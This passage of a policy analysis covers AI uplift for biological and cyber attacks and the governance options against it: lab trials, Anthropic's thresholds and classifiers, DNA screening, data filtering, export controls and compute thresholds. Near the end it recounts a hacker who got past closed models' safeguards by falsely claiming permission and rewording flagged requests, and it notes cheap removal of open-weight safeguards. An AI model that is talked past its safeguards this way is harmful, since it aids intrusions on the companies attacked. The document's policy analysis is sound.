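The other results slightly favor AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The most notable was growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63%. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so these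 models may not have helped at all, but they very probably didn't make such novices five times as successful.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group's confidence in the models fell between week two and week eight. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies.

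### What a null result leaves open

Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, too few for the trial to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would matter a great deal to a hazard floor, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

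AI helped novices much more with work on a computer than with work in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of security-relevant biology tasks. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), that study had 57 novices, who used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial used models of the same generation, so its smaller effect is probably due to the physical work and the way novices used the models, not a difference between the models.

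Apart from Hong and colleagues' trial, the *Threshold Exceedance* comparison lists only two other laboratory studies. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten, and its results leaned in favor of AI, but it was too small to provide strong evidence.

Later models could fix some of the failures in the trial more easily than others. Choosing the right DNA sequences is a computing problem, and the agents in ABC-Bench were already better at designing DNA than the median expert. The novices had access to some models from the same family but apparently couldn't get that ability out of them. A newer model that takes less skill to prompt could close this gap quickly. Keeping cells free of contamination takes practice, however, and a better written answer may add little to what a video already teaches.

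The trial also covered only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. The trial measured average results, but the hazard depends on the most successful users. If one user in a thousand could do something extraordinary with a model's help, a group of 77 would have only a 7% chance of including one. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

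The trial may also overstate the danger. Participants didn't have to buy anything or set up a laboratory. They worked on separate tasks, some simplified, and never had to combine them into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of this while trying not to attract attention.

The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and their age matters as much to the hazard floor as the effect sizes do. CAISI rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 about equal in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Anyone can therefore download a model that is probably better than the ones the novices used, and nobody has published a trial of comparable size with such a model.

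### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

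A CB-1 model increases the number of people who can attempt an attack with a known agent, for which defenders may already have a test, a treatment or a vaccine. A CB-2 model would help groups that already have laboratories and staff make an agent that nobody has prepared for. In the invented figures above, the adviser supplies the knowledge that only 1% of attempts would otherwise get right.

The second judgment has become harder to make. In June, Anthropic called it "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had also revised the threshold for novel weapons in May (Anthropic, 2026), so verdicts from before and after may not be comparable. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR lists the decision's dependence on labor-intensive human evaluations as an issue.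 As far as MCNAIR knows, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May. Evaluations that take much expert time are hard to repeat for every release, and Anthropic released versions of Mythos in June, September and November.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can act on such doubts. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, detects these questions and sends them to the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and education questions. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so it wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. This is a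 real drawback, because the people it shuts out include those who would make vaccines and treatments. With the current version, biomedical organizations can apply for the less restricted Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic can also look for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that models from 2025 were far from able to give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, so their safeguards were mainly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. The company no longer thinks this is enough. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described five cases of research that could have aided weapons development, and banned accounts. None of the researchers said they intended to kill people. Engadget's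 *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* explains that work on a new vaccine can look a lot like work on a weapon, and that Anthropic chose to err on the side of caution. The five cases are therefore poor evidence of how many people are attempting an attack.

### Biology in open-weight models

Z.ai can't watch what people do with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, so preventing misuse depends more on what the model itself refuses to do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The test measured how readily and fully the models answered, not whether their answers were correct.

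The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI saw a similar pattern with hacking requests that had no openly malicious purpose. Both biology tests show only how easy misuse is for people who don't train the refusals out.

SaferAI's more important finding is that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) recounts that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. If open models trail by months rather than years, they have probably also passed the point where such help can be ruled out,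 and they have no lasting protections.

Some developers of open models have begun running their own trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that tested whether an early version of the company's Beam model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, covered only one pathogen, and had too small a sample for statistical significance. It also measured only Beam's marginal risk, so it doesn't show how much help Kimi K3 already gives. Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

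### Screening DNA orders

Most people who want a piece of DNA order it from a manufacturer. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. The company can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, whichever AI model the customer used. Screening makes an attempt less likely to succeed because it can keep the person from getting the DNA. It may also reduce the number of attempts, since a suspicious order can lead the police to the person who placed it.

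DNA companies' screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI tools can redesign a protein to have a different sequence and possibly the same function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this software on such redesigned proteins and found that it missed thousands of them. They then worked with others in the industry to write and install updates, which they report greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

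This resembles a successful software patch and has the same weakness, because the update covers only new versions of known threats. An expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre describes the harder problem of predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous. Software that searches for resemblances has nothing to compare such proteins with. The agents in ABC-Bench beat the median expert at getting past screening, which is another reason to expect that companies will have to keep updating their software as models improve.

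Some laboratories can also make DNA themselves with a benchtop machine, without placing an order that a company could check. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, points to a 2023 US executive order that encourages makers of these machines to screen their buyers. Checking a buyer once is weaker than checking every sequence, because other people may later use the machine.

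The law on DNA screening has gaps. In the United States, screening began as a voluntary industry practice. A new federal policy, listed in a Newsroom America news summary of November 23, 2026, goes further. But NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy covers only federally funded science. It is therefore unlikely to apply to terrorists. NTI says that Congress could close this gap and that the text of a suitable law already exists.

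Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad support for screening from both US parties and the industry, but lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins suggests that US rules could also spread abroad without a treaty if foreign companies had to screen in order to sell to American customers.

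If suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 90% chance of being checked, but a careful one will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The 90% figure therefore overstates the protection. The last few suppliers to start screening matter more than the first few, and a voluntary scheme is least likely to reach them.

### Detection, vaccines, masks and clean air

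If screening fails and somebody releases a pathogen, defenders can still keep the outbreak from becoming a catastrophe. This also lowers the attacker's chance of success in the hazard formula. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers monitoring, response and recovery together, and treats COVID-19 as a stress test that the existing monitoring systems failed.

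Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, health officials who notice an outbreak 20 days sooner face about 300 cases instead of 10,000, and tracing the contacts of 300 people is feasible. Early detection makes the response more effective but doesn't stop an outbreak by itself, and officials who then wait 20 days to act lose all the time they gained.

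Vaccines can end an outbreak, but they take time. The first COVID-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, a record. The vaccine alliance CEPI wants to cut this to 100 days. If nothing slowed the spread and cases doubled every four days, a single case would become 33 million in that time, compared with about 6,000 if cases doubled every eight days. Factories would only then begin to supply the world, so something else has to slow the outbreak in the meantime.

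Masks and clean air can do that even if nobody has identified the pathogen. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light clean the air by removing or inactivating germs in a room. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. Masks that prevent 45% of infections would lower that number to 1.65, as would equally effective air cleaning, and the outbreak would still grow. Using both would lower it to about 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. Two measures that are each too weak to stop an outbreak can therefore stop it together, so adding the second may help much more than adding the first.

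Good respirators can also let the workers who run power plants, water systems and food supplies keep working during a severe outbreak. This would prevent deaths from the breakdown of those services, which could rival deaths from the disease in a bad enough pandemic.

These defenses differ in how well they withstand better AI. A vaccine works against a particular pathogen, and an attacker with a very capable model might aim for one that existing vaccines don't cover. An air filter that removes tiny particles works on almost anything airborne, including agents nobody has seen before. Memory-safe programming languages help to protect software in a similar way. But filters do nothing about diseases that spread by touch, food or insects, and they have to be installed beforehand. Refitting the world's schools, offices and hospitals would take many years, so an adaptation buffer of a few months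 would help only if most of the work were already done.

Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is meant mainly to reduce the number of attempts, unlike the other measures. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues discuss it as a form of deterrence. A government that expects other states to trace an attack back to it has a strong reason not to attack. The threat of being identified matters much less to somebody willing to die. Good defenses may also deter attackers who expect an attack to fail.

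### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Safeguards added after training are easy to remove because they only suppress knowledge that the model still contains. Developers can instead keep that knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology.

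The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. Most documents contained fewer than two and were kept. In the more selective version, a small AI classifier then selected which of the others to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version used only the list and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data.

The filtered models knew much less about the targeted topics, with no measurable loss of other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this training far better than conventional safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

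The computing for such an attack still costs only a little over $100. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the whole attack needs roughly 10^19 operations, and a dollar buys 10^17. Finding the right text is harder. The research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, although it contains only fairly harmless material. They suspect that truly dangerous data would be harder to assemble. If so, filtering would stop people without expertise but do little against a well-funded team with its own experts, and such a team could publish the restored model for everyone else.

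Filtering also fails when users supply the missing information. In an open-book test, where each question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding a technique that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text helped against this, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the right document could also read it without a model. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is less convincing for a capable agent, which might find and combine a hundred documents that a novice couldn't follow.

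The models in the study were far weaker than frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on a four-choice biology test. The study can't rule out that a much stronger model might work out some of the filtered knowledge from ordinary biology.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extended the method to specialized models that learn from protein sequences, whose developers usually publish the weights. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and actively suppressed a subject during training, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with one billion parameters, restoring the knowledge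 then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. A filter that is too broad, however, would remove knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this problem by removing individual words or fragments, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents.

The greatest limit of filtering is that it applies only to developers who choose to do it. Most frontier developers already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities*, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Nobody can filter the training data of a model that is already public. And if nine out of ten developers of equally capable open models filter their data, an attacker can still download the tenth developer's model.

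If nine of ten developers filter their models and the tenth does not, the filtering still helps as long as the tenth is behind. If the best unfiltered open model trails the best filtered one by a year, defenders get an extra year before a given level of dangerous biological knowledge becomes public. They lose that year as soon as one leading developer publishes an unfiltered model.

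## Controls on open weights, chips and research: whether governance can lower the floor

A control on AI can prevent a capability from spreading, delay its spread, or reduce the harm after it has spread. Prevention lowers the hazard floor directly, because the capability never reaches people outside its developer's control. A delay lowers the floor only to the extent that defenders use the extra time. Most of the controls that governments were considering in late 2026 would only delay a capability's spread, and some wouldn't affect attackers at all.

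### Who may download a model

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe, rather than choosing between fully open and fully closed. Most models could stay freely downloadable. If a model passed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights.

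Verified downloads would probably only delay diffusion, because each one creates another copy that somebody could leak or steal. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of losing control of the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 18% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 500. A sandbox creates no such copies, so it can prevent the weights from spreading as long as the developer keeps them secure.

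Neither arrangement restrains other developers. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. In May 2025, for example, just as Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4, the Chinese company DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1, which then beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. (Those benchmarks don't measure the weapons risks that worried Anthropic, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous.)

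Voluntary restraint also becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. If five developers can build a dangerous model and each has a 20% chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 67%. With 20 developers it is 99%, even though each is as careful as before. Özcan and colleagues therefore want government safety institutes to agree on common tests and thresholds. These would have to bind nearly every capable developer to prevent diffusion.

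Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which did very little to reduce the risk. In the earlier model of fading risks, defenders working at their normal pace would remove about 0.5% of the capability's effect in that time, or about 6% if they worked twelve times as fast. Such a delay would be more useful if the release depended on a result instead of a date. For example, a developer could wait until its partners had fixed the flaws that the model found in an agreed list of programs. Waiting for an outside assessment like CAISI's would have extended Z.ai's delay to about five weeks.

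Safeguards that survive modification would be better than any delay, since a developer could then publish a useful model without its most dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues discuss methods including training that resists tampering, encryption that lets only key holders modify a model, and "unlearning", which tries to erase selected knowledge, but they consider all of these early-stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, lists 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Evaluation and monitoring are harder than for closed models because testers need to know what a model can do after an attacker has retrained it, and nobody has a list of the copies to monitor.

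The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. At that price, safeguards inside the weights stop few people other than casual users.

### Export controls in China and the United States

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so Beijing has more influence than Washington over when a capability becomes public. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source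 releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft does not affect GLM-5.3, which is already public. For future models, even a simplified license might give officials a chance to stop or postpone a release, but they probably wouldn't use it often. The House report notes that China's State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but also that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If officials did so for commercial or strategic reasons, they would hold back the most valuable models, which aren't necessarily the ones that would add most to the hazard floor.

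American policy has been strictest with models that their developers can still withdraw. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

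The US government has mostly not restricted open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, explains that a January 2025 rule placed export controls on some closed models' weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally repealed most of it, including the category for model weights, in November 2026. In August the White House told AI companies about a voluntary program for testing models before release. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the program covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and leaves out American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government may review open-weight models later if their capabilities jump.

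| US measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for renting advanced chips to Chinese companies | In force since November 19 | Delay |
| Ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China | Proposed for the annual defense bill | Delay |
| Penalties for distilling American models | Proposed | Delay |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary, closed models only | None for open weights |
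| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems | Proposed | None |

The November rule addresses a loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, names Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore suspected of selling such access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chip exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for American companies.

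The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, these would do roughly 10^25 operations in a year. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough computing for a fairly large training run without anyone needing a license, and more if it used several unlinked data centers.

If the rule halved the computing power that Chinese developers can use, it would set them back by about four months, assuming that algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips 1.3-fold. A tenfold cut would set them back by a little over a year. The delay wouldn't grow over time unless the gap in computing power grew too. It would be shorter for a model like GLM-5.3, which needed no new pretraining run.

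Congress may add a longer delay. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed chip restrictions for the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The main one would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The government still allows sales of the previous generation case by case.

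Measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, also slow Chinese developers down. In September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, that had distilled American models on an industrial scale (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Anthropic responded by stopping users from editing a model's earlier reasoning, blocking tens of thousands of accounts and charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic says this cut the amount of reasoning that customers can extract by 90% to 99% (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). But a developer can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation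 attacks*).

Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports a pending bill against distillation and wants the government to put the companies responsible on the Entity List. American firms need a license to export technology to a company on that list. Z.ai (Zhipu) was already on it when it published GLM-5.3, so a listing doesn't prevent a release.

Two other proposals would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. One bill covers software built on those models, and a section of the Senate's defense bill covers models derived from them. Such rules could protect agencies from hidden flaws or biased behavior, but they wouldn't stop criminals from using the models, because criminals don't get them through federal procurement.

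Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). More American releases would reduce dependence on China, but each additional developer that publishes near-frontier weights could raise the hazard floor by releasing a dangerous capability, unless American developers follow stricter release standards than their competitors.

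### Compute thresholds and how they age

Regulators often use training compute to decide which models need oversight, because it is easy to calculate before a model exists. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US order from 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26.

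A fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models each year as algorithms improve. If they become six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^27 training operations today will take less than 10^26 after about 15 months, or after about 25 months if the improvement is threefold. A threshold of 10^26 already does not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

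Regulators could lower the compute threshold as fast as algorithms improve. After three years, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23. With cheaper chips, a training run of that size would cost roughly $600,000, so the rule would cover universities and many small companies as well as a handful of large developers. Eventually the regulator would either be unable to inspect everyone or have to stop restricting the capability. This is why Toner expects any restriction on a fixed level of ability to be temporary.

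Testing what a model can do avoids part of this problem. The White House program does this, although Xinhua cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies and officials may disagree about which capabilities are "state-of-the-art". That standard also rises with the frontier, so a model with last year's most dangerous hacking ability no longer qualifies, even though the ability is just as dangerous. GLM-5.3 would probably not have qualified even if the program had covered Chinese open-weight models. To limit a hazard floor, a program has to test models for particular dangerous abilities, regardless of how many other models are better.

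Compute thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to test first. They can also trigger obligations before release, which is when controls on open weights have to work. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor open weights afterward.

### An agreement that also limits research

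The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, published a much stricter plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility where inspectors could check its use. People could keep using existing models.

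The plan also bans research that would make algorithms substantially more efficient, because otherwise its limits on computing would soon fail. At 40% of its rated speed, a cluster of 16 H100s does about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so its owner would need five years to reach 10^24. If algorithms improved sixfold a year for three years, a year on the same cluster would then do the work of about 4 × 10^25 operations today. That is less than half of 10^26, but within the range used to train many recent frontier models. If the ban slowed progress to 1.2-fold a year, a year on the cluster would do the work of only about 3.5 × 10^23 operations after three years.

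Inspectors would have to verify where the world's AI chips are, what the monitored chips are doing and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Locating the chips is the easiest task, because only a few companies can make advanced ones and large clusters use a lot of electricity, but inspectors would still have to find the chips already sold. Checking what a chip is doing is harder, because the owner may have legitimate secrets and training can look similar to ordinary use.

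Limits on research would be the hardest to verify, because a promising idea may need only a few people and a small computer. To enforce them, the plan relies on legal bans, national intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The experiments described earlier suggest that these measures could work for some kinds of progress but not others. The advantage of transformers over older designs became large only in large training runs, which inspectors could see. But Patel and Han measured their large gains from better data in runs of 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the plan's limit. Nobody would notice a run that small, and a secret improvement in data could spread in a single file.

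No agreement can recall the weights of GLM-5.3, the published papers on how to train such models, or what thousands of engineers know. People could continue training the downloaded weights on unregistered clusters. The plan would therefore leave today's hazard floor in place for a while, but it would cut off nearly all new arrivals, which no other proposal in this section attempts. In the model of fading risks, existing capabilities would then add only about 1.5 percentage points to the sum of the hazards over all future years. Without a stronger open model appearing every few months, defenders could work through the flaws that existing models can find.

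This makes MIRI's plan the only one of these proposals that could make the total risk from diffusion finite, assuming the ban lasted as long as the danger, which is a large assumption. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist yet and that further progress in AI could make its plan less effective. One year of sixfold progress since November 2025 has already made a run of 10^24 operations as productive as one of 6 × 10^24 was then. Countries outside the coalition could also undermine the agreement, and the coalition would need some way to make them comply. Bostrom's doubts about restricting technology in general apply most strongly here.

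### The case for hardening instead

Tom Uren, who writes about cybersecurity policy, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 26, 2026), he argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. He thinks they should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private computer systems.

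Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was careless enough to edit his resume, which included his full name, on a hacked server he used to launch attacks. He often gave the models only vague instructions, and Claude worked out the rest. Both models are closed and have safeguards, but he told them he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. Uren concludes that a model can't distinguish a criminal from a legitimate tester without information about the user's intent.

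He was right about hacking, since GLM-5.3's weights were public nine weeks after his column appeared. But his example doesn't show that restrictions are useless. The developer of a closed model can ask for proof of identity and permission before providing the most dangerous help, and can close the account of somebody who lied. Neither is possible for a downloaded model. GLM-5.3 has made advanced exploit-building public, but that is no reason to publish a model that could replace the experts needed to develop a novel biological weapon.

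Hardening takes time too. Uren himself calls it "a heavy lift", and some industrial equipment stays in use for a decade. Delaying attackers' access to tools is most valuable when defenders are working hard to patch their systems, so restriction and hardening complement each other more than Uren's argument suggests.

Defenders also need capable models, and sometimes open models are the only ones they can use. Hugging Face found this when it turned to GLM-5.2 after its break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims.

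Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies in The Next Web that Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. In a case like the Hugging Face incident, the company under attack also wouldn't need an open model if American developers could quickly verify it and switch off the relevant safeguards. Open models would still have some defensive value for a small security team in a country where no developer offers verified access.

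A stronger objection, made in a Just Security article, is that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the world toward Chinese models. This is convincing as long as Chinese developers publish the most capable weights, since a ban on weaker American ones wouldn't prevent or delay anything. It is a reason to prefer a common rule for both countries to a ban by one.

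Restrictions also concentrate power. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely on expensive closed ones. Those who do rely on closed models can lose access because of one government's decision, as happened when the Commerce Department's letter of June 12 led Anthropic to turn off two models for all its customers everywhere. Nobody can turn off GLM-5.3 in this way for people who run their own copy. Under MIRI's plan, a few governments would decide which research is legal for everyone, and could use that authority to protect themselves or their favored companies.

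Researchers would also lose access. Another Just Security article warns that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. Researchers need the weights to study how models work, including how to make their safeguards harder to remove. A sandbox can support some of this work, but the developer still decides which experiments people can run.

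U.S. law is also an obstacle, because courts there are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do.

The political choice in 2026 was often between a broad ban and no rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models is a terrible idea, as the industry does, but that they should not be exempt from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. For ordinary models, this last position is the most sensible. It would require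 developers to test for a few dangerous abilities before an irreversible release, but would not restrict most open models.

Companies that host open models could reduce harm after a release without recalling the weights. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent access from a cloud provider, which can check its customers and look for misuse. These checks don't cover people who run a model on their own machines, a group that will grow as running costs fall.

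### When a competitor's release loosens safeguards

Some developers' safety policies allow them to relax safeguards once someone else has released a similar model without such safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

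A similar provision in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's additional contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. The 2026 rewrite, with its separate recommendations for the whole industry, goes further in the same direction.

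The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If anyone can download a model that answers a biology question, a closed model's refusal to answer it may inconvenience a vaccine researcher without stopping an attacker. A careful developer could also lose customers to a careless one without making anyone safer.

But the clauses can turn a hazard floor into a reason to accept more risk. Suppose an open-weight model without working safeguards adds 0.05% to the annual hazard, and a closed developer then considers dropping its own safeguards. Most attackers who want a model's help can already get it from the open one, so the change would add only another 0.01%. Each such decision seems minor, but if five developers reason this way in turn, together they add 0.05%, as much as the open model did.

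The open model's 0.05% hazard gives frontier developers more room for their own risk under a comparable-release clause, whereas a ceiling on total hazard would leave them with less.

The safety of a clause that lets developers relax safeguards once a comparable model is public depends on what counts as comparable. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but looked far behind GPT-6 Astra on long attacks. If a developer treated GLM-5.3 as comparable in hacking generally and relaxed all its hacking safeguards, it would also give attackers help with long attacks that they couldn't get from GLM-5.3. A safer clause would apply to one ability at a time and require evidence that attackers can already use the public model for that ability. It would also require developers to restore their safeguards when their next model became clearly better than the public one.

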